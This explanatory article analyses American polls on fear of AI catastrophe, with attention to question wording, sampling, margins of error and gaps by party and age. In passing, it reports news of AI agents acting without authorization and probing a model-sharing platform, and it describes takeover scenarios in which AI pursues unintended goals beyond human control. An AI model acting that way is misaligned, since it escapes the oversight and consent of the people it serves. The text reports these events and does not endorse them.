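# Who fears AI catastrophe: age, place, occupation and politics

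## What surveys measure when they ask about AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction, mass death or the permanent loss of human control over society. People who take the possibility seriously usually describe one of two routes. AI systems that plan and act with little supervision might pursue goals nobody intended, and people might be unable to stop them. Or people might deliberately use AI to do enormous harm, for example by building weapons. By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were discussing the danger in public. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on American developers to cooperate in slowing down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call. President Trump has dismissed such warnings,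 according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

American pollsters have asked the public about AI catastrophe many times, with very different results. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll for the magazine The Argument at the start of June in which 27% of voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In a mid-September poll for the news outlet Politico, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Two weeks later, in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. All three figures can be right because the polls measured different things: belief that extinction is likely, belief that the risk is at least moderate, and concern about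 the threat.

### Unease, concern, likelihood and salience

General unease is a negative overall view of AI. Pollsters measure it by asking whether AI will do more harm than good, or whether people feel more fearful than hopeful. How many people express unease depends a good deal on how the question is asked. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reported a CNN poll in which three-quarters of Americans said AI's rapid growth left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, only 39% expected AI's impact on the United States over ten years to be negative, but 35% chose a middle answer that the survey offered. Responses also depend on whom the question is about. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% rated generative AI, the kind that produces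 text and images, as very or extremely risky for society, and 23% rated it that way for themselves.

People may dislike AI for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy, and 58% expected a negative effect on jobs.

Catastrophe concern is how worried a person says they are that AI will cause a catastrophe. YouGov (2026), an online polling firm, asked people from March 31 to April 2 how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Eighteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat. Questions of this form don't separate how likely people think a catastrophe is from how bad they think it would be. A respondent who gives extinction one chance in a hundred may still answer "very concerned" because it would be so bad. Another may read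 the question as asking about probability and answer "not very".

Judged likelihood is how probable a person says the outcome is. Someone can think the end of humanity is likely but feel little concern, because they expect it in a distant century or have made peace with it. Other people worry about an outcome they consider unlikely. The Argument's 27% and Politico's 63% are both measures of judged likelihood, though Politico's respondents were rating a risk, which is a looser idea than a probability.

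Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person votes or acts on. Surveys can measure it by asking people to pick their top issues, or by asking how worried they are about each issue on a list. The Argument asked voters for their two most important issues, and 6% named AI, Jain reported, far fewer than the share who thought extinction likely. Fox News asked about each issue separately and found 86% of voters extremely or very concerned about inflation and 81% about healthcare, with AI well below both.

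### How wording moves the number

The table sets the polls' questions side by side, with YouGov's spring survey added because it came before the summer's news.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Respondents | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 31–April 2 | 1,099 adult citizens, online | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 18% very, 27% somewhat, 22% not very, 16% not at all, 18% not sure |
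| The Argument, from Jain | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, from The Express Tribune and Landymore | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |

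Politico's 63% combines everyone who chose "almost certain", "significant" or "moderate". Without the moderate group the figure is 37%, and the "almost certain" group alone is 17%. The Argument's 27% falls between those two, so the polls differ much less than their headlines do. Politico also didn't define "moderate" for respondents. One person may have had a 5% chance in mind and another 40%, and either could consistently tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely. Politico asked about risk, and a person can see a moderate risk without being afraid of it, but press coverage reported the answers as fear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put "fear" in its headline, and Landymore's used "terrified".

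Quinnipiac did ask about concern, but about something milder than extinction. Its respondents only had to worry that future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, which includes threats that people eventually overcome. YouGov's respondents had to worry that AI "will cause the end" of humanity. The answer options also differed. YouGov offered "not sure", which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's sample fell outside the four substantive answers. Excluding people without an opinion raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 55% and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 74%. This narrows the 28-point gap by 8 or 9 points, assuming that the unsure would have split like everyone else. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) covers a still milder concern, reporting that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which need not endanger the species.

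Letting people choose from a list pushes the number the other way. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) asked which of eleven named dangers were most likely to cause human extinction and let respondents pick up to three. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, and "robots / artificial intelligence" 16%. A person who thought AI fairly likely to end humanity, but thought three other things likelier, would not appear in that 16%. (Three percent chose a zombie apocalypse, which gives a rough idea of how many answers in such a survey are jokes or careless clicks.)

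People also tend to agree with the statements pollsters give them, as two YouGov polls show. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and 61% called it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. Five months later, YouGov asked the opposite, how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. 54% said this was likely or had already happened, and only 27% thought it unlikely. Some people may have changed their minds between the polls, but it is hard to believe that so many did. Many respondents have surely thought little about extinction by AI, so a majority who agree that it is likely may partly reflect the same tendency.

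### How much the summer's news could explain

The Argument finished interviewing on June 3, while Politico and Quinnipiac published in September, and news about AI in between probably affected at least some of the later answers. Quinnipiac University Poll presented its result as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", meaning AI systems that take actions nobody authorized. On the day Politico published, The Express Tribune carried a story that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two months before a major hack. Landymore reported that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's call for a slowdown was in the news on September 12, the day before Politico's pollster, the London firm Public First, began interviewing.

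Some surveys point to rising concern, including YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found concern well above its 2023 level among liberals but not among conservatives. Because it compares results three years apart, it cannot show whether concern rose during one particular summer.

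General unease about AI barely changed. In September, 53% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has better evidence for the first part of the summer because it surveyed the same 1,241 people twice, in February and March and again between June 16 and July 19. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, well within sampling error. The survey could detect a shift, since opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. But its interviews ended before the September warnings, and concern about catastrophe could have jumped even if general unease held steady.

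The summer's news probably added fewer than 20 points to concern, as a rough upper limit. The Argument's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% are 46 points apart. YouGov had already found 45% concerned in early April, so 18 of those points predate the summer and come from asking about concern instead of likelihood, along with differences in who answered. The missing "not sure" option accounts for another 8 or 9. That leaves about 20 points for the news and Quinnipiac's milder wording together, and the wording must account for some of them. A firmer estimate would require identical catastrophe questions asked of comparable samples just before and just after the summer, but no pollster did this and published both totals.

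### Who ends up in the sample

Polls also differ in how they find people. In a probability-based sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, uses this method. NORC picks households at random from a list covering about 97% of US households, contacts them by mail, phone, email and in person, and keeps those who agree as a standing panel. It then draws a random sample from the panel for each poll.

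People selected at random for a survey may not take part. In AP-NORC's May 2026 poll, about 25% of the households approached had joined the panel, and about 26% of the members invited completed the survey. Multiplying these rates gives a response rate of 6.6%.

YouGov uses an opt-in panel. It selects respondents from people who have signed up to take its surveys and tries to make the selection resemble the country. For a March 2026 poll by UMass Lowell (2026), YouGov interviewed 1,092 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched a model of the adult population by gender, age, race and education. Fox News instead starts from a national file of registered voters. In one of its AI polls, 751 people spoke to live interviewers and 250 answered online after getting a text message.

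All of them then weight the results. If young men are 12% of the population and 6% of the respondents, the pollster counts each young man twice. YouGov's April weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent's answers could count almost a hundred times as much as another's. Weighting corrects imbalances in the traits the pollster includes. YouGov weights by gender, age, race, education, region, voting history, party and voter registration, but neither YouGov nor AP-NORC weights by use of AI. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and education, and heavy users of AI view it more favorably than people who never use it. An opt-in poll could therefore be wrong about AI even if it is right about an election. It is much harder to say how large such an error might be, or even whether it would raise or lower measured concern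 about catastrophe.

### Why figures for groups are noisy

The margin of error describes how far a survey result is likely to fall from the true figure because of chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of *n*, and 95 out of 100 such samples would land within that distance of the true figure. Halving the margin requires a sample four times as large.

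Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count five times and others hardly at all carries less information than its size suggests. The design effect measures this loss. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 people in its summer survey, for which the simple formula gives a margin of 2.70 points. The survey's design effect was 1.67, so its weighted sample was about as precise as an unweighted sample of 790. Multiplying the simple margin by the square root of the design effect, 1.29, gives the 3.48 points that the center published, allowing for rounding.

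A common approximation sets the design effect at one plus the variance of the weights, when the weights average one. YouGov gave the standard deviation of its April weights as 0.809, so the design effect is 1.65 and the margin is 3.8 points, as YouGov reported. Politico's published margin of 2.2 points is what the formula gives for 2,064 people before any allowance for weighting. With a design effect like the other two, it would be nearer 2.8. The same applies to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a weighted survey of 2,000 adults that also reported a margin of 2.2. Differences between polls' published margins therefore sometimes reflect whether the pollsters allowed for weighting.

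These margins apply to the whole sample. A crosstab, the table that splits a poll's answers by group, rests on far fewer people in each column. In its May poll AP-NORC interviewed 412 Republicans and 486 Democrats, counting people who lean toward a party, and gave margins of 5.9 and 5.8 points. Suppose that 50% of one party and 56% of the other had expressed some worry. Each figure carries its own error, and the two errors are independent, so the margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

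√(5.9² + 5.8²) ≈ 8.3 points.

The six-point gap could easily be chance, since a gap must be about 8 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The poll's overall margin of 3.8 points is far too low a threshold for comparing the parties. The sum of the two party margins, 11.7 points, is too high, because a chance gap that large would require both samples to miss badly in opposite directions. The threshold is somewhat lower for answers well away from 50%, at about 6.6 points when both figures are near 20%. It is higher for comparisons with independents, because AP-NORC surveyed 219 of them and their margin was 8.7 points. A gap between independents and Democrats must exceed 10 points.

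Age groups are smaller still, with the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveying 213 people under 30 and 289 aged 65 or over. If the survey's overall design effect holds within each group, the margins of error are about 8.7 and 7.5 points, and a difference between young and old must exceed 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Claims that a gap has widened over time are the hardest to support because they depend on four uncertain figures. Two polls of AP-NORC's size would have to show the party gap growing by nearly 12 points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

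### Tests for a claimed group difference

A claim that one group fears AI catastrophe more than another should rest on the same question, with the same answer options, put to both groups. This rule is easy to break by accident, for instance by comparing one poll's figure for young people with another poll's figure for old people. Ideally, the preceding questions should also match. Fox News warns readers of its polls that question order, as well as wording, can influence results. People who have just spent ten minutes answering questions about deepfakes and job losses may give gloomier answers about extinction.

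The groups must also be large enough for the survey to detect the gap in question, using the calculation in the previous section. If a pollster does not publish a group's margin of error, readers can roughly estimate it from the group's size and a design effect of about 1.7. A group of 150 people then has a margin of about 10 points, which is too wide to detect anything but a very large difference.

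Finally, another pollster should find the same thing, because a difference in one firm's poll may be due to chance. YouGov splits each question by gender, age, race, education, party, 2024 vote, income and region, which allows 24 comparisons between groups. Even if no real differences existed, about one of the 24 would pass a 95% test by luck, and that one would be the most likely to make headlines. A firm also uses the same panel and weighting method from one poll to the next. If the older volunteers on its panel are unusual, it can find the same false age gap every time it asks, with smaller margins of error as interviews accumulate. A pollster that recruits differently is much less likely to repeat the mistake.

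## Liberals, conservatives and the party gap in the United States

In 2023 YouGov found American liberals and conservatives about equally concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026 concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

The swing of 20 points, from a small conservative lead in 2023 to a 17-point liberal lead in September, is unlikely to be sampling error. Suppose each poll had included only 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, with a design effect of 1.7. Each group's figure would then have a margin of error of about 7 points. A gap in one poll would have to exceed 10 points to stand out from chance, and a change in the gap between two polls would have to exceed 15.

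Some of the rise could come from people changing their political label. If worried moderates start calling themselves liberal, the share of liberals who are worried rises even if nobody becomes more worried. But this is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 42% to 61%. Even if every new liberal were worried, the number of liberals would have had to grow by about half.

Other September polls found similar gaps between the parties. In YouGov's poll for The Economist, taken September 18–21, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, as did 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken September 24–28. The two pollsters recruit differently, so a quirk of YouGov's panel can't fully explain the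 gap. But AP-NORC asked about pace, which may worry people because of jobs or electricity bills, and only YouGov measured the divide in concern about the end of humanity.

### Agreement before 2026

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center regularly measures general unease by asking whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean toward (Pew Research Center, 2025). The sample was large enough to detect a party gap of about 4 points.

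In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew (2025). Pew figures quoted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) show that the share of Democrats who were mainly concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The Republican share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, which implies it was 59% in 2023. The Republican decline therefore narrowed the gap more than the Democratic increase did over those two years.

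This pattern differs from the one in catastrophe concern, where conservatives' views did not shift. It also barely affected the national total, since opposite movements in the two parties can offset each other. Pew Research Center (2026) put general unease at 52% in June 2026, the same as in 2023, and the surveys in between found 50% and 51%.

Democrats and Republicans also gave similar answers about human survival. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to *Poll* (2023), a news item from the radio station WIOD. The statement was easy to agree with, since "could someday" covers almost any possibility.

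*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), published that summer, reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 people interviewed in October 2025. Respondents rated AI's risk to society on a five-point scale. Among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, between 84% and 87% chose at least the middle option, "somewhat risky". Among Democrats, 49% chose one of the top two options, as did 47% of Republicans. Nearly nine months after Donald Trump returned to office, Democrats and Republicans still gave much the same answers about how risky AI was.

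### The older finding that conservatives were warier

Before chatbots became popular, psychologists had reason to expect conservatives to worry more about AI than liberals. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five online studies. In the first, 400 people read a short introduction to AI, including a warning that it might develop its own goals and hurt humans. They then rated how risky it was to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. More conservative participants felt less comfortable with AI diagnosing diseases or driving cars, and thought both uses were riskier.

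The effects were small. A person one standard deviation more conservative than average was about a fifth of a standard deviation less comfortable with driverless cars. Conservatism by itself accounted for 4% of the variation in people's answers about cars and 1% of the variation in their answers about medical diagnosis.

In the second study, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from evaluating jokes to flying planes. Conservatives were slightly less trusting than liberals, but only when failure would be serious. In the third study, conservatives thought it riskier than liberals did to let AI drive a car, but not to let it recommend music. Castelo and Ward attributed this pattern to conservatives' greater sensitivity to threat, which would matter only when failure could do serious harm.

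By that logic, conservatives should be especially worried about human extinction, where the stakes are highest. But in 2023 they were at most 3 points more worried than liberals, and by 2026 they were much less worried. Part of the explanation is that Castelo and Ward studied particular uses of AI and excluded machines with general, human-like abilities. When they asked how risky it was to rely on AI in general, the link with conservatism was too weak to distinguish from chance. That question was their closest measure of concern about catastrophe, and participants answered it just after reading that AI might hurt humans. Conservatives may never have been much more afraid of catastrophe than liberals.

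A lasting trait such as sensitivity to threat cannot explain why conservatives were the warier group in one year and liberals were a few years later, so the rest of the explanation must be something that changed. In 2021 few people had a partisan reason to like or dislike driverless cars. By September 2026 the president and his critics were disputing AI policy, and people could answer questions about it based partly on whether they supported him.

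The last two studies tested ways to make conservatives more favorable to AI in healthcare. Some participants read that AI would reduce disease, an appeal to purity, and others that it would make care fairer. Conservatives responded about equally to both, but liberals were noticeably less supportive after reading the purity argument. A further test on self-described conservatives, with added appeals to tradition and patriotism, also found no effect. The healthcare result is too narrow to show that liberals' views of AI are generally easier to change, but it is consistent with the later trend.

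### When the gap opened

In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Among Democrats, 46% were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. If each party made up about a third of the sample, that gap is slightly larger than chance would normally produce. The question did not name AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

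The table puts this result in order with the others. A positive difference means that Democrats were more worried.

| Interviews | Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | prorevnews, from Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | +1 |
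| October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | AI is highly risky for society (top two of five options) | 49% | 47% | +2 |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will be bad for the United States | 45% | 38% | +7 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will be bad for the United States | 41% | 36% | +5 |
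| September 18–21, 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| September 24–28, 2026 | Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | +22 |

The party gap in the last column appears to open after October 2025 and grow rapidly, but some of the growth probably comes from the questions, since the last two ask about seriousness and speed. Within 2026 only the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated a question, and its party gap did not grow. Both of its party differences could be due to chance, because only a gap of more than about 7.5 points would be statistically significant. Either the parties moved apart after mid-July, or they disagree much more about danger and pace than about whether AI is good or bad for the country.

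National totals for catastrophe concern give a better idea of when liberal concern rose. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A smaller YouGov (2023) poll that November found 43%. According to YouGov, the total then fell to 37% in March 2025 and recovered to 43% that June. It was 45% in early April 2026. If liberals are about three in ten adults, a 19-point rise among them should add nearly 6 points to the national figure, but no such increase had appeared by April 2026. Unless moderates had become less worried by then, most of the liberal rise probably happened over the next five months, as news about AI agents acting without permission accumulated and company executives called for a slowdown.

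### Intensity and urgency

Perhaps Democrats and Republicans both see a risk and differ only in how serious and urgent they think it is. That would reconcile the agreement found in 2025 with the gap found in 2026. If so, similar shares of each party should say there is at least some risk, but different shares should choose the stronger answers to the same question.

In the Wisconsin survey, the parties were within 3 points of each other on seeing at least some risk and within 2 points on seeing a high risk. So the September gap cannot be a long-standing difference in intensity that earlier, milder questions missed. If Democrats now feel more intensely about AI's risks, the change came after October 2025.

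The new gap extends beyond the most worried people. YouGov counts people as concerned about the end of humanity if they answer "very" or "somewhat". In September, more than half of conservatives gave neither answer, compared with 39% of liberals, a gap of 17 points. Some of those conservatives probably still see a remote possibility of catastrophe.

The evidence for a difference in urgency is stronger. Labow reported that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 15 and 16, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The parties differ more on whether the government is doing enough. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said it had done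 too little to regulate AI. The gap was about as large in early spring, at 77% to 53%, well before the September warnings.

That 22-point gap overstates the disagreement about AI, because Democrats are generally readier than Republicans to regulate business. Some of the gap would probably appear for any large industry. The question about pace doesn't mention the government, so it is less affected by views on regulation, but the parties were 22 points apart on it too. Most Republicans want AI to be safe, and a narrow majority think it is moving too fast, but they are less likely than Democrats to think the country is on a dangerous course.

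Democrats also expect more harm of other kinds. In the Annenberg survey, they were 16 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to be bad for jobs and 21 points more likely to expect it to be bad for the environment, but only 5 points more likely to expect it to be bad for the country overall. A broad question about AI can miss large disagreements about particular harms, so Pew's parity is not proof that the parties agreed on everything in 2025.

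### Why liberals might have moved

YouGov found that concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by 1 point among conservatives. Perhaps only liberals responded to events, or perhaps opposing effects largely cancelled out among conservatives. For example, the summer's news could have raised everyone's concern by 9 points, while politics raised it by another 10 among liberals and lowered it by 10 among conservatives.

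People in the middle could help to tell these possibilities apart, because their concern should have risen by about 9 points in the first case and stayed flat in the second. In September, independents were 16 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, and 8 points less likely than Democrats. Republicans were further from the middle, which is indirect evidence that something may have been holding their concern down. On regulation, though, independents' views in the Annenberg survey were close to Republicans' and differed more from Democrats'. The Annenberg figure is rough because the survey included only 157 independents, and neither result measures change.

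A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about what position supporters should take. Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports. Republicans who hear this may conclude that the danger is exaggerated, while Democrats may take his opposition as a reason to believe the warnings. Only the Democratic reaction would raise liberal concern, so Republicans following their leader explains at most why conservative concern has stayed flat.

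Many Republicans still did not know the president's position on AI safety by mid-September. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of them thought he put innovation ahead of safety, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% weren't sure. While 77% approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% had no opinion of his handling of it. Republican voters normally know where he stands on issues they regard as a test of loyalty, so AI was probably not one of them.

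Democrats had a clearer idea of Trump's position. Sixty-three percent thought he favored innovation, and 86% disapproved of his AI policy. But 95% disapproved of him generally, so many may have been expressing a view of Trump rather than of AI. The poll is consistent with Democrats reacting against the president, but it doesn't show that this reaction made them more afraid of AI.

**Competition with China.** People whose priority is staying ahead of China may oppose a slowdown even if they think AI is dangerous. Fortune reports that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say it is highly important for the government to compete with countries like China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a similar emphasis among Trump's voters in Politico's poll. This can explain why fewer Republicans say that AI is moving too fast. It doesn't readily explain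 why fewer conservatives fear the end of humanity, since wanting to beat China has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. Some people may play down the danger to avoid an uncomfortable choice, but that would only keep conservatives' concern low, not make liberals more worried.

Liberals may have come to see AI as the project of a few powerful companies that they distrust. People who think executives will cut corners have reason to fear what those companies build, and warnings from inside the companies would confirm their suspicion. Unlike the explanation based on China, this one predicts a change in liberals' views in particular. It also fits their other worries about technology. In the YouGov survey, 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on economic inequality, and the gap was wider for its effect on the environment.

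The evidence on companies themselves is weaker. In late September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. That share must include many Republicans, and a single national figure can't show whether distrust grew faster among liberals, which is what matters for this explanation. As recently as October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 57% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported industry funding for AI research, so Democrats had no special objection to companies at that point. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new local data centers rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so if this was a backlash against the industry, it happened in both parties.

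People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, and someone who believes officials would step in before a catastrophe may worry less about one. When Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, Democrats lost this reassurance and Republicans gained it. According to Pew figures in The Washington Times (2026), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly.

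Pew's trend in general unease partly fits this explanation. Between 2023 and 2025 Republicans became less uneasy and Democrats more so, as the explanation predicts after a change of president. But Democratic unease had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. The timing of catastrophe concern also fits poorly, because the parties still rated AI's risks almost identically nine months after the presidency changed hands in January 2025.

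Combining the two main forces would avoid that difficulty. On this account, the change of president altered whom people trusted, but this had little effect on fear of catastrophe until the alarming news of 2026. Democrats were then less confident than Republicans that the government would act on the warnings. This explains why liberals' worry rose late and how conservatives could hear the same news without becoming more worried. It seems the most likely explanation, although nobody has tested it directly. Distrust of companies may well have added to the rise in liberals' worry.

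Age could also contribute to the gap. Democrats have a substantial advantage among younger registered voters, according to The Washington Times. This age difference between the parties is too stable to have created a new gap by itself. But if concern rose mainly among the young, it would rise faster among liberals than conservatives even if ideology played no part. Comparing liberals and conservatives of the same age would show how much of the gap age does not explain.

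### What evidence would decide

The most useful data would come from interviewing the same people repeatedly, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center already does. If it also asked about catastrophe and about trust in the government and in AI companies, researchers could see whether distrust or concern came first. If distrust of companies causes the concern, liberals who had lost trust in companies by one survey should show the largest rise in concern by the next. The repeated interviews would also show whether worried people had merely started calling themselves liberal.

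A survey experiment could test how party cues and competition with China affect views on AI. It would randomly assign respondents to three groups. Before answering, one group would read that Trump opposes slowing AI down, another that China is close behind, and the third nothing about either. Any difference between the groups' answers would then be due to what they had read. If Democrats react against the president, those who read about him should express more concern about extinction than other Democrats. The China text should make people less likely to say AI is developing too fast, but barely change their concern about extinction. The survey would have to ask about both pace and extinction, because a change in views about pace could otherwise be mistaken for a change in fear.

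A Democratic president would provide the clearest test of the party-in-power explanation. If the explanation is right, liberal concern should fall within months and conservative concern should rise, even if the technology hasn't changed. If liberals stayed as worried as before, they would more likely be afraid of the companies or of AI itself.

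## Younger and older adults

Younger Americans expect more harm from AI than older Americans do, and their unease has grown faster since 2023. They were also more afraid of catastrophe in 2023, but it is less clear that they still are. In June 2026, older voters were somewhat more likely to agree that people might lose control of AI.

### General unease

In June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 people. It was the first time a majority of that age group had said this. The table shows the share of each group who have said it since Pew began asking.

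| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Through 2025, unease rose with age. In 2024, the share of people who were uneasy was 20 points higher among those 65 and over than among those under 30. By 2026 the gap was only 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Unease among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026, which offset the rise among the young and left the national total at 52% in both years.

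Because young adults lean liberal, their growing worry could have widened the gap between liberals and conservatives, but only slightly. If people under 30 made up 30% of liberals and 10% of conservatives, a 16-point rise confined to the young, like the one Pew found between 2024 and 2026, would widen the gap by about 3 points. The swing YouGov found in concern about extinction was much larger, at 20 points.

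Pew's question weighs concern against excitement, and few older people are excited about AI. Only 4% of those 65 and over were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of those under 30. A retiree who is mildly worried and has no use for AI would count as more concerned than excited. On questions directly about harm, younger people are more pessimistic. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026) reports that in February they were more likely than older groups to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. That 17-point gap is well above the roughly 11 points that chance could produce. Eom and colleagues found the same pattern in October 2025, when 57% of people aged 18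 to 25 rated AI highly risky for society. The share fell with each older group, reaching 44% among those 65 and over.

When asked only how concerned they are about AI, younger and older adults give nearly the same answers. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 78% of Generation Z adults (born from 1997 on) and 82% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964) were very or somewhat concerned.

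Two polls of registered voters also found that younger voters were especially negative about AI or increasingly worried about it. NBC News surveyed 1,000 voters in late February and early March 2026. The share with positive feelings about AI minus the share with negative feelings was −44 points among voters aged 18 to 34 and −20 among all voters. It was +2 among men over 50, but that figure reflects gender as well as age. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that the share of voters under 30 who were extremely or very worried had risen by 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters. If each poll included about 150 voters under 30, a change would have to exceed about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance. The Fox result is therefore weak evidence by itself, though Pew's larger surveys found movement in the same direction.

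One poll strongly contradicts these findings. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulating advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the share more concerned than excited rises from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. Voters were again asked to weigh concern against excitement, and 13% of the youngest group weren't sure, compared with 1% of the oldest, but neither the wording nor the unsure voters can account for the 32-point gap.

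The institute's young respondents may have been unusual. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), only 44% of voters under 35 supported a formal safety review for advanced AI, compared with 74% of those 65 and over. Yet in the Annenberg survey, which used a probability-based panel that same summer, people under 30 were the age group most likely to say the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of the institute's 215 young respondents may have clicked through without reading, which pulls a group's answers toward an even split. The institute adjusted its weights for failed attention checks, but these checks don't catch everyone.

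### The pace of development

In September 2026, adults under 30 were more concerned than people 60 and over about how fast AI is developing, according to Fortune's account of the AP-NORC poll. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist from May 9 to 11 that seemed to show the reverse. In that poll, 79% of people 65 and over said AI development was moving "too fast", the highest share of any age group, compared with 64% of adults under 30.

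The wording can't explain the conflict, because both pollsters offered nearly the same three answer options: too fast, about right and too slow. The cutoffs for the oldest group, 60 and 65, are also too close to matter much.

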